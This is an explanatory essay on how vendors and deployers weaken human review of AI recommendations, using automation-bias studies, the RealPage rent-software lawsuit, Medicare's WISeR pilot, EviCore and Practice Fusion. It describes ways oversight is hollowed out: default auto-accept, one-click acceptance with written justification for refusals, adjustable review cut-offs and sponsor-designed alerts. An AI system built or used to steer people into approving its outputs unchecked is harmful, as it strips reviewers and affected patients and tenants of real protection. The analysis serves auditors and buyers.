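# How vendor design choices hollow out human review of AI recommendations

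## What a human reviewer is supposed to add

Many AI systems used at work only make recommendations. A bank's software proposes refusing a loan, a hospital's proposes a reading of a scan, and RealPage's proposes a rent to a landlord. A recommendation here is an output that takes effect only if a person, or a setting a person has chosen, accepts it. "Human review", "human oversight" and "human in the loop" are all names for this arrangement. The person is there to stop the system's mistakes before they reach anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act both treat human oversight as a safeguard.

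The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. A signature alone is little evidence of either. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also judge oversight by how far it makes harm rarer and less severe. In their account, a person may take over when a system fails, spot and override bad outputs, or work with the system so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Signing off recommendations mostly involves spotting bad outputs. They also warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

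A reviewer who would approve a recommendation whether or not it was right is rubber-stamping rather than reviewing. Even someone who opens and reads every file is rubber-stamping if their screen shows nothing that could lead them to disagree.

### Who controls the screen, the workload and the pay

The vendor is the company that builds and sells the recommending system. It designs the screen, the steps for accepting or refusing a recommendation, what happens if nobody acts, and the reports that managers see. The deployer is the organisation that buys the system and employs the reviewers. It sets their caseloads, time limits and pay, and decides what their managers praise or punish. The reviewer accepts, changes or refuses each recommendation, and controls little beyond their own attention.

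In practice, vendors and deployers both shape the conditions of a review. A deployer can usually change some settings, but only the ones the vendor offers. A vendor that sells its system on the promise of hours saved also affects the workload, because the buyer will plan its staffing around that promise. Who set which conditions still matters to anyone judging a review, since the person whose name is on the decision chose almost none of them.

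### When a review is worth having

An override is a reviewer's decision to change or refuse a recommendation. Two rates describe how well reviewers use overrides. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the false-override rate is the share of correct ones that they override.

Human review adds value only if reviewers refuse wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. A high catch rate doesn't show this by itself, since a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. A reviewer who refuses three in ten at random, without reading them, has a catch rate and a false-override rate of 30%, and the deployer learns nothing about which recommendations were wrong.

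A little algebra shows why. Let q be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate. Let L be the harm when a wrong recommendation takes effect, K the cost of refusing a right one, and t the cost of the reviewer's time per recommendation. Assume for now that overriding a wrong recommendation puts the matter right. Compared with accepting everything unread, the review gains, per recommendation:

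q·c·L − (1 − q)·f·K − t

If c is no higher than f, the first two terms together can't exceed the larger of zero, which the deployer gets by accepting every recommendation, and q·L − (1 − q)·K, which it gets by refusing every one. Neither policy needs a reviewer. A reviewer therefore adds value only if c exceeds f by enough to outweigh the false overrides and the time spent on review.

If an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each recommendation needs 50 hours to check them all. If the reviewer overrides 40 of the wrong ones, the catch rate is 80% and ten errors get through. Whether the review was worth 50 hours depends on how much later work a missed error causes. In *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) uses ten hours as an illustrative figure. At ten hours per error, the reviewer has saved 400 hours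 of later work, a net gain of 350.

Even a low rate of false overrides can cancel the gain, because right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones. If refusing a right recommendation also wastes ten hours, then 35 such refusals, a false-override rate of under 4%, cancel the whole 350-hour gain. If it wastes only one hour, the reviewer could wrongly refuse more than a third of the right recommendations and still break even.

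If the same reviewer skims, spending 20 seconds on each recommendation and catching five errors instead of 40, the time sheet shows about 44 hours saved. But 35 more errors get through, and at ten hours lost per error, that adds up to 350 hours. Lijo calls the time-sheet view the "stopwatch" and the full account the "ledger", and notes that the errors often burden someone other than the deployer. If that person is a patient or a tenant, for example, the deployer's own accounts may look better with the skimmer.

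Some systems make so few errors that checking every output takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's model, this happens when the error rate is below about 0.85%, assuming that an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and that missing one loses ten hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that threshold requires auditing 352 outputs without finding an error, so someone has to review a sample carefully before there is a case for dropping the review.

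This arithmetic can't be done from the acceptance rate, which is the share of recommendations that take effect unchanged or within a stated tolerance. The careful reviewer above, with no false overrides, accepts 96% of recommendations. A reviewer who refuses 40 at random has the same acceptance rate but would catch only about two errors. The acceptance rate for VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, also fits either kind of reviewer. The EDPS cites an external audit that found police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases.

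### Automation bias

People who work with automated advice tend to follow it instead of checking for themselves. Researchers call this automation bias and first described it in aviation. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they act on wrong advice. Reviewers of recommendations mostly risk errors of commission.

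Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed decades of experiments on automation bias and on complacency, meaning lax monitoring of a system that usually works. They found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Attention was central to their explanation, since complacency appeared when other tasks competed for it.

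Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, searched 13,821 papers, with a focus on healthcare, and kept 74. Most research showed that decision support improved performance overall, but it also introduced new errors. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), quantifies these errors by pooling four studies, three of people reading heart tracings and one of staff checking drug-infusion orders. Participants went wrong in 231 of 427 cases with erroneous computer output and in 172 of 407 without it. The pooled increase in risk was 26%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 44%.

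The effect is real but moderate. People in the comparison groups erred about 42% of the time, so most of the mistakes that looked like obedience to the computer would have happened anyway. Goddard prefers a cleaner measure, which counts only the cases where someone had the right answer, saw the advice and switched to a wrong one. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies. In one of them, 7% of cases went from right to wrong, but the share of right answers still rose from 29% to 50% after clinicians used the system. The thesis gives a less pessimistic account of training than Parasuraman and Manzey do, though the studies it cites conflict.

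All of that concerns older software. For current AI systems, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. That works out to overriding about 28% of the right advice and about 39% of the wrong advice. Participants overrode the AI often, but their overrides only loosely tracked its errors.

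Two other experiments allow the same calculation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos and then saw an AI judge's scores, with errors planted among them.

| Experiment | Catch rate | False-override rate |
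|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 39% | 28% |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 39% | 23% |
| *EduPanel* (disagreement with the AI's score) | 44% | 10% |

The experts in *EduPanel* were best at telling correct AI scores from incorrect ones. They had the advantage of committing to their own scores before seeing the AI's, and they were instructed to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them. They still let more than half of the planted errors pass without marked disagreement.

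At the rates from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a reviewer of the 1,000 recommendations above would stop about 19 of the 50 errors and refuse about 260 right recommendations. This estimate is rough, since people who see fewer errors probably refuse less often. But it shows that a reviewer can refuse far more right recommendations than wrong ones even when the catch rate is comfortably above the false-override rate. Refusing a wrong recommendation also doesn't guarantee a right decision. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion then answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

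### Three causes of a weak review

A low catch rate can come from the reviewer's psychology, the workload and incentives the deployer sets, or the vendor's design. Researchers use much the same division. Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish personal, situational and automation-related characteristics, and Gaube and colleagues distinguish human, organisational and technical factors.

There is strong evidence for a psychological explanation of why reviewers defer to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%,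 and even the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers had made up the suggestions, the study measures deference to what people believe is AI advice, and is weaker evidence of how often a real product would mislead them.

Deployers can make human review much worse. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Incentives can also improve review. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants readily followed AI advice that was usually wrong, but they consulted the AI less and overrode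 it more when rewarded for accuracy.

The vendor's share is harder to measure. Goddard's thesis cites one study in which wrong advice was more persuasive when the screen displayed it prominently, and another suggesting that showing the system's status misled people less than giving a command. A third, on complacency, found that moving the monitoring task to the centre of the screen made no difference. These are single studies of old systems. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is more informative. Between two of its interfaces, the false-override rate fell from 32.2% to 22.6%, and the catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People followed the AI more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Because the advice was right three times out of four, the extra compliance produced more correct decisions overall. A vendor could truthfully present that as an improvement, even though reviewers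 caught fewer errors.

A reviewer's beliefs about the system's accuracy may also matter, and much of what they believe comes from the vendor. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking AI drafts. When the reviewing model was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The test does not show whether people would respond as sharply.

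Most of this research treats design as a feature of the system, like accuracy or speed, and seldom as the choice of a company that may earn more when people accept the system's recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size of automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. That leaves room for the reviewer, the deployer and the design all to be causes, but doesn't apportion blame among them. The remedies differ, though. Training addresses the reviewer, staffing and pay are for the deployer to fix, and a bad screen calls for a different contract or product. So the useful question for a buyer, an auditor or a court is how many more wrong recommendations the same reviewer, with the same workload and pay, would have caught if the vendor had designed the screen differently.

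## A documented case: accepting and refusing in RealPage's rent software

Vendors seldom publish what they tell their own staff about getting customers to accept recommendations. Some of RealPage's guidance is public because the US Justice Department quoted it in an antitrust lawsuit, filed in August 2024 and amended in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The department and nine states accused RealPage of gathering confidential data from competing landlords and using it to recommend higher rents than a competitive market would bear. The plaintiffs wanted to show that landlords had stopped pricing independently, so they described step by step how a property manager accepts or refuses a recommendation. A court could still decide the claim without considering whether anyone really reviews the recommended rents.

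RealPage is a Texas company with more than 100 products for landlords. Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, told Real Estate News (2026) that the software in the lawsuit brought in only 7% of revenue. The complaint centres on two programs, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which recommend a rent for each floor plan (a group of apartments with the same layout). The plaintiffs estimate that landlords use them to price roughly 30% or more of apartments in hundreds of local markets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Plaintiffs’ Response in Opposition to Defendant RealPage’s Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). RealPage (2024) said in a public statement that critics were exaggerating its market share.

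### The morning review

RealPage asks property managers, who run apartment complexes for landlords, to review the day's recommended rents by 9:30 each morning. They can accept a recommendation, keep the previous day's rent, or override the recommendation with another figure. Overriding is a refusal, and so is keeping the previous day's rent when the software recommends a change.

A property manager can quickly accept recommendations in bulk, but must justify each refusal in writing with "specific business commentary". This goes to a pricing advisor, usually a RealPage employee assigned to the landlord. Within an hour of the manager's review, the advisor accepts the prices they agree on and takes any dispute to the landlord's regional manager. The plaintiffs give the example of a property manager who wants to lower a rent that the software recommends raising. In a client training, a RealPage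 employee who managed advisors said the advisor would then "stop the process and reach out to our partners", meaning the property manager's supervisors.

RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) lists some things a landlord may know about that aren't in the software's data, such as roadworks, apartments that aren't ready, or a new complex going up across the street. Suppose the new complex opens, and the software recommends raising the rent on one-bedroom apartments from $2,000 to $2,050. The manager thinks $1,975 would be wiser. To charge that, the manager has to write an explanation, persuade an advisor and perhaps defend the decision to a boss. Accepting $2,050 along with the rest of the morning's recommendations takes no extra work, and if the apartments then stand empty, the manager can blame the software.

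Even when a manager succeeds in rejecting a recommendation, the software still affects the final rent. According to the complaint, YieldStar and AIRM adjust the prices of individual apartments after the manager has accepted or rejected the figure for the floor plan. One client complained to RealPage that the software was designed to persuade people to take the recommendations, "almost like we made it hard to do anything but".

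The employee who led the training called the advisors part of a system of "checks and balances", and the client agreed that it stopped property managers from acting on emotion. A manager who is tired of showing empty apartments might cut rents too readily, and a second opinion could save the landlord money. But in the workflow the plaintiffs describe, only disagreement with the software triggers the check. If a manager approves an increase that will leave apartments empty, the advisor enters it with the other agreed prices. A check on the manager's judgment in general would also require reasons for some acceptances.

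Landlords can use their own revenue managers in place of RealPage's advisors, and refusals may then go to those employees. RealPage first requires these managers to pass its certification, a multi-day course in which they observe and lead pricing calls and take a written exam. It's reasonable to train people on complicated software before they supervise its use, but the person who judges a refusal has then learned from the vendor what a good refusal looks like. The plaintiffs worry instead that staff from competing landlords, sometimes trained in the same session, will all price the same way. They make a similar point about RealPage's own advisors, since in at least 683 zip codes one advisor was responsible for properties managed by different landlords.

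### Auto-accept

Both programs also have an auto-accept feature, which approves any recommended rent within set limits without anyone looking at it. The default limits are a change of 3% a day and 8% a week. The landlord can adjust the limits or turn the feature off.

On a $2,000 apartment, the default limits allow a change of $60 in a day and $160 in a week. If each week's limit applies to the new rent, and the software recommends the largest permitted increase four weeks in a row, the rent reaches about $2,720, a 36% rise that no person has looked at. The default settings wouldn't prevent this, though it may be rare or may never have happened.

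A landlord can also enable partial auto-accept. If a recommended change exceeds the limits, this setting accepts as much of it as they allow. In the plaintiffs' example, the daily limit is 4% and the software recommends a 5% increase, so the rent goes up by 4%.

This weakens the limit as a safeguard, because people most need to review the largest changes. For example, the same 5% recommendation would raise the rent on a $2,000 apartment to $2,100. On the first day, partial auto-accept raises the rent to $2,080. If the software still recommends $2,100 the next morning, auto-accept also approves the remaining $20, an increase of less than 1%, so the full recommendation takes effect a day late with no review.

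According to the complaint, RealPage's onboarding guidance was that "AUTO ACCEPT should be confirmed as 'on' with parameters in place." Its AIRM training described a longer-term plan to introduce the feature, build trust, and eventually have clients willing to run it with "very wide parameters", which the training explained as "accept all recommendations". Advisors learned to hold an "accountability conversation" with clients who were reluctant to widen their limits, or to give them a refresher on short-term and long-term goals.

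Some landlords didn't want auto-accept. RealPage trained its advisors to persuade them to switch it on with limits of 0%. At that setting the feature never accepts a change, so the landlord appears to give up nothing. But the next conversation is then about raising the limit to 1% or 2%, rather than about whether software should approve rents by itself. The plaintiffs say RealPage gave this advice for that reason. RealPage also suggested that advisors question whether a client who wasn't ready for auto-accept was ready for revenue management.

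Auto-accept can still be sensible if most recommended changes are small and easy to reverse, because a manager's time may be better spent on the few that aren't. But to set the limits well, a landlord needs to know how often recommendations of each size are wrong. The guidance that the plaintiffs quote bases wider limits on the client's trust, which can grow simply because nobody is checking the recommendations.

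In January 2018, the director of revenue management at Willow Bridge, a large landlord, asked her counterpart at Greystar, a competitor, how it used auto-accept. Greystar's director sent the company's standard daily and weekly limits and the days of the week on which it used the feature. The U.S. Department of Justice cited the exchange when it announced its case against the landlords. The limits amount to a policy on how fast rents may move, so they are useful to a competitor. They also deserve more thought from a landlord than a setting confirmed during installation. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the federal settlement requires users to set them.

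### What landlords agree to

According to the complaint, landlords who buy RealPage's pricing advisory service accept three conditions that go beyond the morning review. They agree to quote rents to prospective tenants only from YieldStar or AIRM, to change leasing agents' commissions so that the agents' incentives fit "the objectives of revenue growth", and to judge the software officially by revenue growth rather than occupancy.

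When a manager disputes a rent recommendation, who turns out to be right can depend on the measure used. Suppose a building has 100 apartments, and 96 are rented at $2,000 a month, bringing in $192,000. The software recommends $2,100, the manager objects that tenants will leave, and the landlord sides with the software. Three more apartments fall empty, and the other 93 bring in $195,300. The recommendation looks right because revenue is up 1.7%, but the manager was right that occupancy would fall.

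In its FAQ, RealPage distinguishes "revenue optimization" from "rent maximization" and points out that an empty apartment earns nothing, so a landlord who charges too much also loses revenue. It adds that landlords who prefer full buildings can configure the software accordingly. Revenue is a reasonable goal for a landlord, but one who wants a full building and also buys the advisory service has agreed to revenue as the official measure when its own aim is occupancy. Neither revenue nor occupancy measures how tenants fare, so a manager could catch every recommendation that was wrong for the landlord and still miss every one that was wrong only for tenants.

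### RealPage's defence

RealPage says that it recommends rents and landlords decide them. In its 2024 statement, the company said that its customers "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject" recommendations and "are never punished for declining". On its current product page, *Smarter Revenue Management for Multifamily Operations*, it promises that "Customers always have the final say." Stronger support for its position comes from the FAQ, where RealPage warns customers that agreeing with the model 100% of the time may be a sign that they are using it badly.

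That warning is hard to reconcile with a training plan whose stated end point was for clients to accept every recommendation. The company wrote the FAQ for the public in 2022, the year press criticism of the software began. The training material is better evidence of what advisors learned to say to clients.

The plaintiffs' own account partly supports the defence. The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) counted more than 125 uses of "recommendations" or a variant in the 87-page original complaint, and noted that the complaint didn't expressly allege an agreement on price between RealPage and any landlord. The amended complaint puts the average acceptance rate for new leases at 40–50% by RealPage's definition, so landlords did refuse recommendations.

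RealPage's promises are to landlords, but the person reviewing the rents at 9:30 is a landlord's employee, who may not have the final say. A landlord can have complete discretion over its rents while its manager has to explain every refusal and risks a call to a supervisor. RealPage may well never have punished a landlord for declining a recommendation, but the manager who declined it could still have faced consequences at work.

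The landlord shares responsibility for that burden. It bought the advisory service, agreed to its terms, and employed the supervisors who heard the disputes. At least one client liked the arrangement. But RealPage designed the workflow, wrote the guidance, and in most cases supplied the person who received the refusals, so a landlord that followed RealPage's advice would have ended up with all three.

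The product page also promises to "Cut daily pricing reviews from hours to minutes". A better interface might make a faster review just as good. But if landlords give managers only minutes for the review, having the final say matters less, because managers have no time to work out whether a recommendation is right.

### How far the facts are established

No court has found that RealPage's workflow operated as the plaintiffs describe, and RealPage disputes their account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that both sides consented to it without testimony or a trial, and that it is neither evidence against any party nor an admission. RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman said "we deny any wrongdoing" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025). A federal judge approved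 the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

The states are still suing. RealPage argued that the federal deal made their claims moot, and the states urged the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The court then refused to dismiss the case, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports. The ruling is a win for the states but does little to establish the facts, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would add up to a plausible claim.

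Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. It ended in October 2026, when a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court "has not decided who is right or wrong", according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The District of Columbia has its own lawsuit, but a judge has vacated its March 2027 jury trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

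The allegations are not equally strong evidence. The instruction to confirm auto-accept as "on" comes from RealPage's own guidance, if the plaintiffs quoted it accurately, but their statement that a landlord who enables auto-accept "functionally delegates pricing authority to RealPage" is an argument. The plaintiffs also chose which passages to quote, and training material is evidence of what advisors were taught to do, not how often they did it. The quoted passages also don't show how many bad recommendations managers accepted, or how many more they would have caught if refusing had been as easy as accepting.

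The product has probably changed as well. When RealPage settled, it said it had "already made or planned" the changes in the agreement (RISMedia, 2025). A landlord buying the software today would need to check the current screens and settings to see whether any of this still applies.

Whatever a court eventually decides about RealPage, the workflow in the complaint contains features that a buyer or auditor can look for in any system where people sign off recommendations:

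- an agreement with the vendor to change staff commissions to fit a goal such as revenue growth
- auto-accept, its default limits, and the pressure to widen them
- bulk acceptance, when each refusal needs a written reason and may reach the reviewer's boss
- a daily deadline, and the number of recommendations to review before it
- an official measure of success that favours the software's side of a dispute
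- an acceptance rate that depends on how close to the recommendation a price must be to count as accepted
- confidence in the software that nobody has tested by checking whether reviewers catch known errors

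## Find out who is paid when a recommendation is accepted

A vendor's stake in a recommendation is the difference between what it earns if the reviewer accepts the recommendation and what it earns if they reject it. A buyer or auditor can often work this out from the contract. The stake can vary between recommendations from the same system. For example, a vendor that earns a fee for each treatment an insurer declines to cover gains when a reviewer accepts a recommendation to decline, but not when they accept a recommendation to pay.

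The terms that settle this are seldom all in the price schedule. The things to look for are:

- the event that triggers a payment, and who records that it happened
- the baseline, if the fee depends on savings or gains
- anything that cancels a payment afterwards, such as a successful appeal
- how far the fee falls if the vendor's work is poor
- any promised result that the vendor has to demonstrate to keep the contract
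- income the vendor receives from anyone other than the customer

### A flat subscription sold on promised gains

A customer on a flat subscription pays the same however many recommendations are accepted, but an extra acceptance may help the vendor keep that customer. If the vendor promised gains, as RealPage did with revenue, and those gains come only when people follow the recommendations, an extra acceptance is worth the increase in the chance of renewal multiplied by the profit from a renewed contract. That is close to nothing for one recommendation among thousands, but a change to the screen or the settings can affect thousands at once, so a vendor on a flat fee can care a great deal about the acceptance rate.

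Insurers hire EviCore, a company owned by the health insurer Cigna, to handle prior authorization, the requirement that a doctor get approval before a treatment for the insurer to pay for it. EviCore does some of its work for a flat rate, but that wouldn't remove the pressure to show savings, because clients have little reason to stay without them. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in October 2024 that EviCore promises insurers a 3-to-1 return, meaning that they pay out three dollars less for every dollar they spend on its services. One former employee described pressure from business leaders to show "a strong enough impact to justify the contracts".

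### A share of the savings

Other vendors earn more when less is spent on care. MultiPlan, now called Claritev, earns fees from reductions in medical bills. EviCore also has "risk contracts", under which it takes responsibility for paying claims. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore keeps the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. When it keeps the whole difference, it gains $1,000 by declining a $1,000 scan.

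The US government has published the full formula for one such fee. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, began a six-year pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies review requests for treatments that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, a vendor's fee for each denied request is:

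0.25 × B × (1 − d) × m

B is usually the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months when a patient had the treatment. The discount, d, is the share of claims that Medicare's existing contractors were already denying as medically unnecessary. The multiplier, m, depends on the vendor's quality score.

Suppose B is $1,000 and d is 3%, the example figure CMS gave when it invited companies to apply. With a good quality score, the vendor earns $242.50, before costs, if a reviewer accepts its recommendation to deny and the denial stands. It earns nothing if the reviewer approves the request instead. The worst possible quality score lowers m from 100% to 90%, which reduces the fee by $24.25.

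CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the design discourages wrong denials. The vendor gets one payment per patient and treatment, no matter how often the doctor resubmits the request. It has to cover the cost of every resubmission, and it loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds.

The strength of that deterrent depends on how often doctors persist. Suppose a clinician's review costs the vendor $40, while software could approve the request for almost nothing. A wrong denial then costs the vendor $40, plus another $40 if the doctor resubmits and wins. On average the vendor still comes out ahead unless doctors overturn about 72% of its wrong denials, and that threshold rises as reviews get cheaper.

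CMS also audits decisions, and the results feed into the quality score. But a vendor that fell from the best quality band to the worst could make up the lost income, before costs, by getting about 11% more denials to stand. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a vendor from the pilot, and these are much more serious threats than the multiplier.

The vendor's fee rises with the price of the treatment, so an auditor could look at denials of expensive treatments, where the vendor gains most. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes the vast majority of spending on the targeted treatments to skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds. An auditor could also look at requests denied for technical errors or insufficient documents, because the guide's conditions for payment don't exclude all such denials. If the doctor then gives up,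 the vendor can earn the same fee as for stopping a useless operation.

### Who can refuse a denial in WISeR

CMS requires a clinician to review every denial but lets software approve requests without one. This sensibly puts human review on the decisions the vendor profits from. But the vendor supplies the clinician, who therefore works for the company that earns more if they agree to the denial.

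Medicare's regional claims contractors have no such stake, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. They formally approve or deny each claim, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in a decision reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026) that the vendors' determinations bind the contractors. The contractors' approval or denial is therefore not a second review, although it could look like one on a process chart.

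CMS has two rules on vendors' conflicts of interest, but neither addresses the conflict created by the fee. Vendors must document that their ownership creates no clear conflict, and they can't sell doctors anything to secure an approval.

### WISeR's first results

Use of the targeted treatments fell almost immediately. A study described in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Over the first six months, patients in those states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, though the gap narrowed in the second three months. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

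Prior authorization probably caused the drop. Levin-Scherz (2026) points out in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that use did not change significantly for treatments that CMS had planned to include and then left out.

The share-of-savings fee may not have caused it. Medicare already required prior authorization for some outpatient procedures, and its ordinary contractors did the reviews. Half-yearly spending on a group of those procedures fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023, and CMS attributes part of the drop to prior authorization. In Vermont, where EviCore reviewed scans for the state's Medicaid program, cardiology requests fell 38% in just over a year. An EviCore executive said that doctors make fewer inappropriate requests when they know someone is watching, while doctors say the process deters them from making legitimate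 ones. A WISeR vendor earns nothing from treatments that doctors neither request nor bill for.

The launch looks worse in internal records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them and released about 1,000 pages in September. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes a further batch, which contains letters CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. One vendor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and another had sent none. CMS told a third, Virtix Health, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. CMS threatened to withhold payment from a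 fourth, whose online portal had not opened on time.

Two of the vendors replied in the released letters and mostly blamed a rushed start. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials, but that figure means little without knowing how many requests were made and how many denials doctors later overturned. Those numbers would also show whether the deterrent CMS describes is working.

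### A fee per completed outcome

Some contracts charge a fee for each finished case, such as a customer complaint closed or a job filled. The definition of "finished" matters more than the size of the fee, because it determines whether the vendor earns more when a reviewer accepts a recommendation. If a case counts as finished only when the system's recommendation takes effect, each extra acceptance earns the vendor the whole fee, minus any extra cost of completing the case. If the customer pays whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation, an extra acceptance earns the vendor nothing more.

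Unlike a share of savings, a fixed fee for each accepted recommendation gives the vendor no extra reason to push the recommendations with the most money at stake. But the vendor still gains from anything that gets more cases through as recommended, including faster and shallower review. A waiting period can weaken that incentive if the vendor loses its fee when a customer reopens the case. Similarly, in WISeR, CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling what vendors have earned.

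### Payment by someone who wants a particular decision

A customer's contract with a vendor may not show what third parties pay the vendor. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied doctors with software for patient records, made its money from drug advertising instead of software sales, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020). In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reports that the company admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from a major opioid company in exchange for using its software to influence what doctors prescribed.

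Practice Fusion used alerts that prompt a doctor about a patient's care. The government alleged that drug companies had helped to design some of these alerts and had selected the medical guidelines behind them, the National Law Review reports. The alerts about pain were inconsistent with the guidelines of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The Department of Justice said that Practice Fusion, in its pitch to drug companies, promoted the extra sales the alerts would bring.

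When a sponsor pays for an alert, the value of an extra acceptance to the vendor depends on its value to the sponsor. A drug company would pay up to the profit it expects from the additional prescriptions, and it would bargain with the vendor over how to split that profit. Even if the sponsor pays everything in advance, the vendor still wants doctors to follow the alert, because good results help it sell the next one.

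The criminal part of the settlement included a fine of about $25.4 million and the forfeiture of nearly $1 million in proceeds. Not all of the rest was a penalty for the alerts, because the settlement also covered claims that the company had falsely certified what its software could do.

### Did the incentive change the product?

A financial motive is easy to find in a contract, but it may not explain every awkward button. Of these cases, only Practice Fusion has admitted a direct connection, acknowledging that it took money in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. Even in that case, the effect on patients is less certain. The Department of Justice said doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after receiving sponsored alerts, but some of them would have prescribed the same drugs anyway.

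The evidence on EviCore is testimony. Its algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval. It can approve a request automatically but can't deny one, so requests that score too low go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Some insiders called the algorithm "the dial", and five former employees told ProPublica that EviCore could adjust its cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 75% to 95% sends many more requests to review, and more reviews lead to more denials. Several former employees said EviCore had adjusted the cut-off without its clients' knowledge when it wasn't saving them enough money.

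If they're right, EviCore used human review to increase denials. Someone who knew only that a person reviewed more of the cases might have thought the safeguard was stronger. One doctor who had worked there said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour.

EviCore disputes that profit drives its decisions. Cigna said on its behalf that it uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the teams handling algorithms and contracts work separately from the reviewers. ProPublica found that EviCore denied almost 20% of requests in Arkansas in whole or in part, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. The difference is weak evidence of manipulation, because EviCore specialises in expensive procedures that may deserve more scrutiny.

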